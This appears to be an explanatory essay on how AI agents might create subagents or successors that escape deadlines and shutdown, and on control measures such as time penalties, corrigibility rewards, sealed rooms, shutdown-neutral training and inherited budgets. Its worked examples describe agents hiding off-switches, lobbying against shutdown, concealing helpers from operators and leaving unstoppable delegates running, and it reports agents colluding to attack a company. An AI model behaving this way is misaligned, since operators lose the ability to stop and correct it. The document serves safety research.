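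Even agents that know the deadline may leave work until late. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith) studies games in which a group must perform an unpleasant action a certain number of times within a fixed number of steps. Each agent wants the group to finish but would rather others did the work. Delaying tends to be the best strategy, and less capable agents may contribute nothing. Learning agents behaved the same way in experiments.

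The button paradox arises only if agents care about what happens after they stop. An agent that runs for an hour and gets no credit for anything that happens later must press the button itself if it wants the point. Limiting only an agent's running time therefore still allows endless postponement, but also limiting which results count for the agent would prevent it.

This problem may not matter in practice, since no real chain is infinite and today's AI agents don't decide what to do by searching for proofs. Fallenstein and Soares reply that a related system based on probabilities fails in almost the same way, and that the informal argument requires only that an agent trust its successor enough. A coding agent could make a similar mistake by ending every session with a note that the next session will run the tests. That would be much easier to fix, because anyone who read a few of the notes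 would notice it.

### Chains that operators build

People who run agents often plan further ahead than the agents do. If the owner of the money-making agent restarts it every morning for years, no agent has to start its own successor.

Running short-lived agents in a long series is already common. In *Mary, Mary, quite contrary, how long do your agents live?*, Tunguz describes a personal assistant whose conversation is wiped every midnight. Each morning, a new coordinator loads his preferences and calendar, and it gives tasks to helpers that run for thirty seconds with only the tools they need. ChatBotKit, which sells software for building agents, limits each automated run to fifteen minutes. An agent that doesn't finish can try again moments or days later, but in a new conversation. The company considers this an advantage because the new run doesn't inherit the old run's assumptions and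 has to check the facts again.

These are an investor's and a vendor's descriptions of their own systems, not tests of safety. In both systems, the series of runs can continue for as long as somebody leaves the schedule on. How much a series can achieve depends on what passes from one run to the next. A run that starts with an empty conversation inherits only changes in the outside world, such as emails that earlier runs sent. But if a coordinator can edit the preferences it loads every morning, one day's agent can influence all later ones.

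Designers can make stopping the default instead. One suggestion is to have an agent pause after a set time and continue only after a decision to give it more time. As agents become more dangerous, designers can shorten the time between pauses. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, thought this would work if training didn't reward the agent's actions before a pause for what it achieved afterwards. Otherwise, the agent could learn to influence the decision.

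His own plan for AI systems uses this pattern at two levels. Top-level agents run for a few days, and human operators decide whether to restart them. Each top-level agent hands most of its tasks to narrower agents with much shorter time limits, and decides whether to restart those. A top-level agent that ran for three days could use 432 ten-minute agents one after another, but people would decide only once, when choosing whether to restart the top-level agent.

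This keeps the chain limited only if the narrower agents don't outlive the agent above them and the people are willing to refuse renewals. If the people approve every renewal out of habit, the chain is as endless as before. Refusing may be hard when the agent's work is profitable and stopping would leave a project half finished.

### Trading along the chain

Trade among agents with short, overlapping deadlines can also keep a long project going. *Non-myopia stories* lists trade with other AI models as one of six ways a short-sighted model could come to behave as if it were far-sighted.

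Suppose a computer will be worth 100 points to whichever agent owns it ten hours from now. Each agent runs for two hours and a new one starts every hour, so each agent overlaps with the next. The agent running in ten hours would pay up to 100 points for the computer, and each earlier agent can buy it to resell to the next. If each sale loses 5% of the value, the computer is worth about 60 points to an agent ten sales earlier. That agent would therefore work to get a computer that will be useful only long after it has stopped. Together, the agents act like a single agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per hour, although each cares only about its own two hours.

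The agents need a way to pay each other while both are running. If their running times didn't overlap, the trade would have to depend on superrationality. Each buyer also has to expect that the next agent will want to buy.

In an endless chain, that expectation could keep the price up even if the computer were never useful to anyone. This resembles the procrastination paradox, because each agent relies on the next and no agent has to deliver anything. If the agents knew which of them would be last, that agent would refuse to pay for a useless computer. The agent before it would then refuse too, and so on back along the chain, so the price would fall to zero.

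Nobody seems to have observed a network of AI agents pursuing a long-term aim in this way, and the example assumes that the agents can find buyers and make deals quickly. But in July 2026, many OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation that METR published in August.

### Can short-sighted agents do long work?

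If short-sighted agents could safely do long tasks, designers would have less reason to build far-sighted ones. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thinks they could, by imitating far-sighted reasoning. One process they might imitate is *HCH* ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary case of endless delegation. A person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies, and so on, with each doing only a little work.

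Hubinger's imitator aims only to make its next output as close as possible to what HCH would produce. If HCH would design a factory that takes ten years to build, the imitator must think about those ten years to get the answer right. But its goal doesn't depend on whether anybody builds the factory. Hubinger argues that it therefore has no reason to deceive people now to get something later.

Yudkowsky objected that whether a system is far-sighted depends on the work it does. Designing a complicated system of molecular machines, for example, means choosing a design for effects that unfold over hours or days, so something has to reason about those effects. Making the individual parts short-sighted doesn't prevent the whole system from doing this, just as a computer can model the future even though its transistors can't.

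Hubinger agreed that the reasoning has to happen but did not agree that it would make the imitator deceptive. Another participant in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that the far-sightedness had moved into HCH, which would then be the dangerous part or, more realistically, would not be capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but accepted that it was probably too weak. He suggested more powerful targets, such as finding the hypothesis with the best combination of plausibility, as judged by HCH, and fit to the data.

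Another objection was that an imitator can't easily copy only the useful part of a far-sighted process. An accurate copy of a process that would deceive people will deceive them too, and a copy too rough to reproduce the deception is probably also too rough to reproduce the planning. Hubinger's answer was to imitate only processes that wouldn't deceive anybody. The imitation is meant to make such a process practical, not safer, because HCH would take far too long to run directly.

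A great deal therefore depends on how accurate the copy is. Yudkowsky replied that people won't be able to make accurate enough imitations in time, and that imperfect ones would be deadly if they did vast amounts of work. If an answer depends on 1,000 consultations and each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Checking could catch many of the errors, but an error shared by all the copies would probably affect the checkers too.

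Hubinger agreed that it wouldn't be safe to multiply a model just because it behaved like a trustworthy person. He wanted a model whose actual goal was to imitate. One critic asked why training wouldn't give it HCH's long-term goals instead. Hubinger replied that the plan was not to train on imitation alone, and that developers would need other ways to make sure they got the right kind of model.

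Hubinger has the stronger logical argument, because an agent can reason about the future without caring about it. A historian can work out what a general would have done next without wanting the general to win. But this doesn't show that developers can train such an agent, and even if they can, Yudkowsky's doubts about accuracy still apply. MONA offers some evidence that foresight can come from outside an agent's own goal, though its language-model experiments involved tasks with only two steps.

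Another participant proposed leaving the long-term planning to people. Human engineers would design the molecular machines, using simulations and narrow searches. For example, a search might try every arrangement of 100 atoms in a tiny box to find the one that best transmits a turning force. The engineers would delete any result that looked as if it could compute. This plan needs no far-sighted AI, but the work can't go faster than the engineers can plan and check it.

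### Errors from one handover to the next

Long work also requires each agent to pass on what matters without damaging it. In 2026, researchers at Microsoft tested a simpler case, in which a model edits the same file many times with little human checking. They had models repeatedly transform a file and then reverse the transformation. If a model made no mistakes, the final content would match the original. The researchers compared meaning and ignored superficial formatting changes.

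According to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% of a file's fidelity over 20 rounds, or 1% to 2% per round if spread evenly. If the same rate continued for 100 rounds, 13% to 35% of the original fidelity would remain. But the errors were sparse and sometimes serious, so an average can be misleading. For Python code, the average loss over 20 rounds was less than 1%.

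The researchers designed the experiment as a stress test and gave the models fairly simple tools. They note that commercial systems can reduce such errors with repeated checks and task-specific software. They didn't test chains of agents that start one another, but the results give some reason to expect that a long chain without checks would drift from its task, at least outside programming.

Losing track of the task would make a chain less useful, but not necessarily safer. If the instruction to stop is in the notes that agents pass on, it can get lost too. With a 1% chance of losing it at each handover, there is a 21% chance that it will be gone after 24 handovers, and later agents might carry on indefinitely.

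### Organisations of limited agents

Some researchers want to build large systems out of limited agents because they think this is safer. In the 2026 position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose using specialised agents with deliberate limits on what they can know, do and spend, instead of a single powerful model. For example, no single agent in a company's assistant should combine access to private data, access to untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication, because an attacker could use a web page to make the agent send the data out.

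Hyland and colleagues note that organisms, companies and scientific communities can do things that none of their members could do alone. They expect a modular system to be easier to inspect, because people can check what passes between the agents and trace a failure to the agent responsible. They accept that a modular system may need more computing power for the same general ability, and that a single agent may do better when a task depends on keeping everything in one context.

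The examples also support the worry about chains. A company can pursue a plan for longer than any employee works there, and a group of limited agents might pursue one for longer than any single agent runs. If a group can have useful abilities that none of its members has, it can also have dangerous ones. Hyland and colleagues recognise some of these risks, including collusion and *Sybil attacks*, in which one participant pretends to be many.

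They also warn about the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work. If it needs broad abilities and unrestricted access to information and tools, the system again has one powerful agent in control. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow tasks, having several of them check one another, and passing safety-critical decisions to people or certified systems. These measures would limit what an orchestrator can do at once, but a narrow task can still go on forever. An orchestrator allowed only to assign laundry jobs could keep starting robots limited to ten minutes each for as long as there were clothes to fold.

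## Giving agents reasons to limit their delegates

The most direct way to prevent endless delegation is to forbid subagents. A ban that worked would end every chain of delegation at the first agent, but designers would have to define "subagent" before they could write the ban into an agent's goal.

### What counts as a subagent

Armstrong's hard cases are an employee, a human whom the agent has persuaded to do something, and a slow computer made of rocks and water. Suppose the laundry robot's goal forbids it to build agents. It can still hire someone to fold, because it didn't build the employee. If the ban extends to hiring, the robot can persuade a visitor that folding is relaxing. The visitor gets no pay or orders, and may not know that the robot was trying to get the laundry folded. The computer made of rocks and water is hard to recognise as an agent at all. A machine could arrange stones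 in a stream so that the current carries out a calculation and eventually opens a gate, and a passer-by would think the stones were landscaping.

Broader definitions of a subagent cover too much. If a subagent is anything that the agent has influenced in favour of its goal, the shopkeeper who sells the robot detergent is a subagent, and a ban on subagents would stop the robot from buying detergent. If a subagent is any physical process that computes something, the thermostat is one too. A narrow ban avoids this problem but leaves gaps for a capable agent to find.

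*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) models subagents, people, falling apples and the weather as the same kind of physical process. The paper doesn't assume that an agent will see any logical difference between a machine it controls with digital commands and a human it controls with messages over the internet. If the agent sees none, its designers have to supply the distinction.

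One reader replied to Armstrong that people delegate all the time by sending others on errands, that errands sometimes go wrong, and that a rule that no subagent may ever fail would itself cause malfunctions. He suggested giving the agent a sense of identity, meaning a distinction between what belongs to it and what doesn't, that is broad enough to include its subagents. Armstrong thought little of such informal suggestions. The reader is right that a useful agent has to delegate, since even buying a train ticket sets other people and machines to work. But deciding whether the employee and the persuaded visitor belong to the agent is as hard as deciding whether they fit a definition of subagent.

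### Charging for time

Designers could allow delegates but make the agent's goal count what they do. Suppose the goal subtracts points for every computing step the agent performs. If the agent sends a hard calculation to another computer, it loses points only for writing the request and reading the answer. A penalty for physical time also covers the delegated work, because the clock keeps running while the other computer works. At 0.01 points an hour, the agent loses 0.1 points for a ten-hour job whether it does the job itself or delegates it. This was one reason Linsefors based her time penalty on physical time.

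A time penalty doesn't increase with the number of delegates, though. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 points per hour, and a job takes 100 hours of work and is worth 1 point. An agent that does the job alone loses 1 point to the penalty and scores 0. If it spends an hour starting 100 delegates, which share the work and finish in another hour, it loses 0.02 points and scores 0.98. The time penalty therefore gives the agent a strong reason to start as many delegates as it can.

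Another reader suggested penalising the agent for the size of the region of space and time it uses. He was addressing a different problem, that relativity allows no single clock for the whole universe, but his penalty would also discourage the agent from using distant helpers. It would do little to discourage it from running 100 copies in the same data centre.

Any such penalty also ends when the agent's own task does. A penalty on time therefore covers a delegate's work only while the agent waits for the delegate, and leaves out any work that continues afterwards.

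### Everything has to be off

Designers can reward the agent for being off at the end and define "off" so that it includes delegates. For a single agent with a clear boundary, "off" can simply mean producing no further output. But a robot can meet that definition while its helper keeps working through the night. Linsefors proposed that an AI counts as off at time T if a person, shown in advance what the world will be like at T, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors are off.

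The shutdown timer can use the same definition. Suppose the robot loses its 200 points if it or any delegate is still running at the check. The original proof still holds, because the robot can always avoid the penalty by starting no delegates and switching itself off. If the judge makes no mistakes, the 5% limit on the chance of an overrun covers the robot's delegates too.

This also removes the indifference that made delegates dangerous. With 200 points at stake, the robot gains by spending half a minute, the time it needs for half a shirt, on giving its helper a stopping time if that lowers the chance of an overrun by more than 0.25 percentage points. An overrun by a helper's helper counts as much as one by the helper, so the robot also has a reason to choose delegates that start no others, or that make sure the others stop. The penalty falls only on the first agent, but it gives that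 agent a reason to limit the whole chain of delegates.

All of this depends on what the judge can see. A program scheduled to start an hour after the check won't be running during it. The judge could decide that a scheduled program doesn't count as off, but would first have to find it, and it could be in any file on any computer in the world. The stones in the stream would be even harder to find.

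An AI can cause harm after it switches off even if it leaves no subagent behind. In one reader's example, an AI alters some physics data before it switches off, and people later run an experiment that they wrongly believe is safe, which destroys the universe. He concluded that building a subagent is only a special case of unwanted influence. Linsefors's condition about danger to the world doesn't help if the judge fails to notice the altered data.

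The definition can also be too broad. If the judge counts an employee as a subagent, she also has to be "off" by the deadline, and the formula rewards the agent equally for sending her home or knocking her unconscious.

### The car factory

A goal can give an agent reason to build delegates that people can stop, but making the agent itself easy to correct can remove that reason. Holtman found this in a simulation of an agent that runs a car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car always earns 1 point. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. If nobody interferes, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

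The simulated agent calculates the best plan from an exact model of its small world, without any learning, so the results show which behaviour each reward function favours. With the plain rewards, the agent lobbies to delay the press, because it earns 20 points a step before the press and 10 after it.

Holtman corrects this by giving the agent a single bonus when people press the button. The bonus equals what the agent could have earned under the old rewards minus what it can earn under the new ones. If the factory runs forever and the discount factor is 0.9, the value in the simulation, petrol production is worth 200 points and electric production 100. The bonus is then 100 points, so the agent gets 200 whether or not people press the button. It therefore has no reason to lobby, and in the simulation it stopped lobbying.

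Holtman then let the agent build a second assembly line at the third step, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. It could build a line that stops on the agent's signal or one that never stops, at the same cost. The uncorrected agent chose the stoppable line, because it would have had to bear the losses from unwanted petrol cars. The corrected agent was indifferent. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the sums at the moment of the press are:

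| | Stoppable line | Unstoppable line |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the old rewards | 400 | 400 |
| Value under the new rewards | 80 | −100 |
| Payment | 320 | 500 |
| Total after the press | 400 | 400 |

Under the new rewards, the stoppable line is worth 80 points instead of 100, because it makes ten more petrol cars during the step the signal takes to arrive. The unstoppable line does far more damage, but the compensating reward fully offsets it. This reward removes the agent's reason to resist the button, but it also removes the agent's reason to limit what its subagent does after the press.

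Holtman tried two remedies. One is to give the agent only 90% of the compensation. The agent then gets 80 + 288 = 368 points with the stoppable line and −100 + 450 = 350 with the unstoppable one, so it builds the stoppable line. But it would get 400 points if no one pressed the button, so it again prefers a later press. In the simulation it lobbied twice, and people pressed the button at the end of the eighth step instead of the sixth.

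The other remedy is a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation before the button press from which an agent with the new rewards could earn less than 5 points. The agent incurs this penalty if it builds an unstoppable line but not if it builds a stoppable one. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With this remedy, the agent built the stoppable line and didn't lobby.

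Neither remedy covers a subagent that makes only petrol engines. The new rewards count finished cars, so an engine line that never stops doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and the agent has no reason to give the line an off-switch. The designers had thought of petrol cars and accounted for them in the rewards. They would also have to foresee and account for every other product of every possible delegate, or penalise any subagent that can't be stopped, which requires defining "subagent" and "stopped".

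Holtman expects that capable agents will usually want to keep some control over their subagents anyway, because an agent that is unsure what it will need next benefits from subagents it can redirect. This is plausible for an agent that has years left, but an agent with ten minutes left has few future needs to be unsure about. He also suggests keeping components with a built-in stop function the cheapest on the market. This fits the problem well because an indifferent agent will choose the cheapest components, but it does nothing about delegates that the agent can copy for free.

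Some delegates can't simply be stopped. In Holtman's example, the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, and the engines go into its cars. After the button is pressed, the agent can end the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or must prevent the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman thinks the limit could be based on property rights, so that the agent has to shut down only what it owns. That would protect the hobbyists but also exempt the employee and the persuaded visitor.

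### A sealed room

The factory's designers had to give the agent a reason to avoid bad delegates. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) instead describes an agent that gains nothing from a delegate in the outside world. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. BoMAI maximises its total reward for the current episode only.

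The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the computer completes the episode, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step, before the door opens. If nobody presses the button, a time limit ends the episode.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and after the sixth BoMAI persuades the operator to leave and start a powerful program somewhere else. Leaving ends the episode, so BoMAI gives up as many as 4 points, and the program can't win any of them back because it starts after the last reward. An ordinary laundry robot with a ten-minute deadline and a network connection, by contrast, can start a distant program in its first minute and benefit from it for the other nine. The argument that limited agents will build unlimited delegates assumed that a delegate helps the agent achieve more before the deadline, and the sealed door makes that false for every delegate outside.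 Designers also no longer need to define a subagent, because nothing outside the room can increase BoMAI's reward, whether it is an employee, a persuaded human or a computer made of rocks and water.

The door isn't enough by itself, because BoMAI also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. BoMAI learns how the world works from experience. From that experience, it could conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory, since both theories predict the same observations as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Under the second theory, an outside delegate would be useful after all, because BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the stored number.

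Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI prefer theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to model those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory. If β is 0.1 and the theory needs ten extra units, its starting weight is ten billion times smaller, other things being equal. BoMAI ends up treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends.

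They prove that if designers make β small enough, BoMAI will probably reach a point after which it always plans with a harmless theory. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The truth about the world is among the theories that BoMAI considers.
2. Every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't harmless needs more memory than the true one.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer, and nothing leaves the room during an episode.

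The argument depends most on the second assumption. To support it, Cohen and colleagues looked at the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents and found that those for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption more plausible, but those programs were not meant to model their own memory chips.

The proof also does not establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes but less often over time, could demonstrate this repeatedly.

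The design has serious drawbacks. Nobody can build BoMAI in its exact form, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, so Cohen and colleagues present it as a theoretical model for practical systems to approximate. Any such system could only produce text for a person in a locked room. It couldn't browse the web or run a factory, and its results would be useful only once the operator left the room and acted on them.

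BoMAI also earns its reward for convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a team could ask it in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They think people can safely correct wrong answers by trial and error, and are more concerned that BoMAI might threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. The operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, since BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator.

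That defence works against threats because they put the operator on guard. It doesn't help when the operator asks for a program to run the factory's night shift and gets one that works well and never stops. BoMAI has no reason to make a delegate outlive the episode or to prevent it from doing so, so it would leave out a stopping time if including one made the program slightly less impressive on the screen.

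### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't require a sealed room. It suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. A laundry robot trained this way prefers folding ten shirts in ten minutes to folding nine in ten minutes, but has no preference between any ten-minute life and any five-minute one. To prefer an option here means only to choose it reliably, so the robot picks at random when it can choose between the two lengths.

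The agent must still lack a preference when what each life offers changes. Similarly, someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be unable to choose after the seller adds chocolate chips to the mint. One more shirt would have given the earlier robot with a stop button a preference, but under Thornley's proposal no number of extra shirts would do so.

In practice, an agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley proves that the trait and some further conditions together imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent works out how well each option would turn out for each possible run length, then adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. It therefore acts as if it couldn't influence when it stops.

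Suppose the robot will stop after either five or ten minutes, with equal probability, and folds one shirt a minute. It could spend its first minute hiding the off-switch, which would cut the chance of an early stop to 1%:

| | Shirts in 5 minutes | Shirts in 10 minutes | Ordinary expected value | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just fold | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Hide the switch first | 4 | 9 | 8.95 | 13 |

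An ordinary robot hides the switch. A robot that follows Neutrality+ folds, because hiding the switch loses it a shirt at either length.

### Training and tests

To train such agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, put an agent through a series of runs in the same environment and pay it less for repeating a length it has already chosen. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

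λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. An agent that chose the short life in its first two runs gets 0.9 times the basic reward if it chooses the short life again in its third, and about 1.11 times if it chooses the long one. But the agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

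An earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested this reward on very simple agents, each trained in a single grid world. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grid worlds, again with coins and a button that delayed shutdown, and tested them on 200 new ones. "Neutrality" measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the lengths, and "usefulness" is the share of the available coins it collects for the length it chose. Agents trained with one learning method scored 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness, and those trained with another scored 0.77 and 0.75. Their usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher, respectively, than those of agents trained with an ordinary reward, possibly because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training worlds.

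The same group also trained language models, which read a description of a grid world and picked one of five courses of action. Later results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* include a harder test, in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 before training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's average fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on at most 1% afterwards.

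This is encouraging for a reward that has no term for resisting shutdown, but 0.30 is still high. A model with a 30% chance of interfering on each of ten independent occasions would have a 97% chance of interfering at least once. The models were also small, with about eight billion parameters each.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In one of the grid worlds, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the time it has, or press the button and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares an agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, and the loss can grow without limit as that coin's value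 rises.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. To be useful in that sense, an agent would have to prefer longer lives, which they want to prevent. Thornley answers that outside such simple worlds an agent can seldom choose its length for certain, so Neutrality+ guides it, and it works well for however long it runs. The agent still won't spend a minute asking for the extra hour a job needs. For designers who want short-lived agents, this is a smaller loss than Thorstad suggests, because they intend to decide the length themselves.

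### Neutral agents and their delegates

One reader asked Thornley whether such an agent might create other agents that resist shutdown, or might not care whether they do. Thornley conceded that it is hard to ensure an agent always prefers delegates that people can shut down, but he gave two reasons for optimism.

The first is that the easiest delegate to make is an exact copy, which has the same lack of preference. To make a capable delegate that does have the preference, the agent would have to change the copy's parameters, probably by training it, and would then face Salib's problem of getting a new AI to share its goals. People could also watch for this one kind of behaviour more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

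Copying preserves the trait, but the trait concerns only each copy's own survival. When people shut down the original, its copies keep running, and people have to find and stop each one. An agent can also get a delegate without copying or training anything, by starting an existing program, such as a simple folding routine that has no attitude to shutdown.

The agent's neutrality doesn't discourage it from delegating. Suppose the robot spends its first minute starting a helper that is as fast as itself. Together they fold 8 shirts if the robot stops after five minutes and 18 if it stops after ten. The sum is 26, compared with 15 if the robot works alone, so it starts the helper. If its goal also counts shirts that the helper folds after the robot has stopped, a helper that nobody can stop is even better, whether the robot stops after five minutes or ten. The experiments provide little evidence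 about this, because an agent in a grid world could only move around, and the example prompt for the language models offered choices about a button and two coins.

Thornley's other reason is that a neutral agent won't give anything up to keep its delegates secret. Secrecy usually helps an agent by preventing its shutdown, and a neutral agent has no reason to prevent that. People would therefore probably notice the delegates and step in. He gave a similar answer to another reader, who imagined an agent secretly building a drone to remove a person standing in the way of its factory. The agent would benefit from secrecy only if people who saw the drone would destroy it and leave the agent running, and Thornley thought they would probably shut down the agent too.

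Operators who found a killer drone would probably stop the main system too. But when they find a stray program on a server, they often just end the program and let the main system continue, and then the robot benefits from hiding its helper. If people stop any helper they can see, the robot gains nothing by starting one openly. If hiding the helper takes one more minute, the pair fold 6 shirts in a five-minute life and 16 in a ten-minute one, for a total of 22, compared with 15 for the robot working alone. A robot with no preference about its own shutdown would therefore still hide its helper.

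## Budgets and permissions that delegates inherit

An agent can hide a delegate only if it can start one unnoticed. If every delegate has to start through the same software, that software can count the delegates, deduct the resources they use from the agent's budget, and shut them down, whatever the agent's goal. The designers then don't have to get that goal right, but their rules must cover the delegates as well as the first agent.

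### Three spending rules

Suppose an agent may spend $10 on computing. If each delegate gets another $10, total spending has no limit, because the agents can keep starting more delegates. Under a *shared budget*, each delegate's allowance comes out of the budget of the agent that started it. Designers can also cap the number of delegates each agent may start and the number of levels below the first agent. With ten delegates each and three levels, there can be at most 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents.

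| Rule | Most agents | Most they can spend |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for each agent | No limit | No limit |
| $10 for each agent, ten delegates each, three levels | 1,111 | $11,110 |
| $10 shared by an agent and all its delegates | No limit | $10 |

Under the shared budget, an agent with an allowance B that spends s itself and gives its delegates B₁, B₂ and so on must satisfy

s + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B.

Each delegate has to follow the same rule with its own share, so total spending can't exceed the original $10, however many levels there are. The chain can still go on forever if every agent spends half its allowance and passes on the other half, with the first spending $5, the second $2.50, and so on. A minimum charge of one cent for starting each delegate would limit the chain to at most 1,000 delegates.

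Caps on the number of delegates are weaker if they count only active ones. An agent that may have ten active delegates at a time can use 600 in an hour if each finishes in a minute. A depth cap limits how long a chain of delegates lasts. If each laundry robot may run for ten minutes and starts its helper in the last second, three levels of helpers keep going for about 40 minutes. If every helper also inherits its maker's deadline, they all stop after ten minutes.

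### Keeping the accounts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes contracts that give each agent a budget for resources such as time, money, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). An agent can issue contracts to delegates, but their budgets must fit within its own. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared could cap an agent's running time, but none had this rule for delegates.

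In a test on 50 research topics, three agents worked one after another, and their allowances never added up to more than the total budget. This is a modest result, because checking the allowances is simple addition. Holding agents to them is harder. One agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The software gets the token count for a language model call only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop the current one from running over.

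One solution is to reserve the most a call could cost before it starts and refund the rest afterwards. Khan (2026) tested this approach in *Token Budgets*. His default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost, which ties up money that other delegates could be using. The estimate can also be too low for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output doesn't cover.

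Delegates that work in parallel can overspend a shared budget. If two of them check the balance at the same moment and see $1 left, both may start a $1 call. In Khan's experiment, delegates sharing a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 trials, but they never did when the counter made each one wait its turn. Khan also built a budget that programmers can't duplicate by mistake. Once an agent has handed over part of it, code that has the agent spend that part again won't compile.

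Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending by agent software from 2023 to 2026. His wider catalogue of 110 entries also includes missing features and requests for them, and 11 of its entries concern work split among delegates. He looked for projects with such problems, so the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are.

### A budget for risk

Money and tokens measure effort, but an action that takes little effort can do great harm. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, therefore separates permission to work from permission to act. Delegates can multiply in a *sandbox*, where outside controls prevent them from causing the harm in question. A delegate's request to do something that could cause it, such as deploying new code, goes to a gate.

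The first agent starts with a risk budget, for example 5%. The gate estimates the chance that a requested action will cause a catastrophe and deducts it from the budget. If too little is left, the gate refuses the request. Agents can divide their budget among delegates but can't copy it, and they can't approve their own requests. The gate deducts the risk even if a person has approved the request.

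The guarantee holds because the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances. If no estimate is lower than the true risk and the deductions total at most 5%, the chance of any catastrophe is at most 5%. This is true for any number of delegates, even if one fault makes several of them fail together. At 1% per action, the system as a whole can take five actions.

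Deducting from a budget for each action, instead of each delegate, leaves more room for useful work. In Wang's simulation, a parent chose one candidate to act. With a 5% budget and a 1% deduction for every candidate, the parent could consider only five. When only the chosen candidate counted against the budget, considering 14 candidates worked best, and the average score rose from 0.697 to 0.737. The candidates were random numbers, not language models.

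The guarantee depends on risk estimates that account for why a delegate made the request. Suppose half of all possible requests are harmless and the other half have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the average risk is 1%. If agents handle the harmless cases themselves and send only the dangerous ones to the gate, five actions counted at 1% each will fit a 5% budget but carry a total risk of nearly 10%.

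Wang's theorem doesn't provide a way to obtain good risk estimates. Showing with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that an action's risk is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, under conditions like those in real use. For a risk below 0.01%, it takes about 30,000. The guarantee also fails if an agent compromises the gate or escapes the sandbox.

Wang also calculates how permission to act can spread without a risk budget. The earlier formulas for chains used the average number of working successors per agent, but this calculation counts only delegates with permission to act. If each agent with this permission creates three candidates and grants it to one in five, the average is 0.6, which is below one, so permission eventually stops spreading. The number of sandboxed delegates may still keep growing, so they need a separate limit on computing.

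Suppose each agent with permission to act has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each agent passes that permission to an average of 0.6 other agents, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the delegation tree is about 1.2%. The chance rises to 9.7% with an average of 1 and 51.9% with an average of 1.4. In the last case, making every agent 500 times safer reduces the risk only to 51.1%, because the tree has a 51.1% chance of growing forever, and an endless tree is certain to produce a catastrophe eventually. These figures assume that agents fail independently and that their number can grow without limit, so they aren't forecasts, but they are a reason to limit the spread of permission.

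### Permissions that shrink

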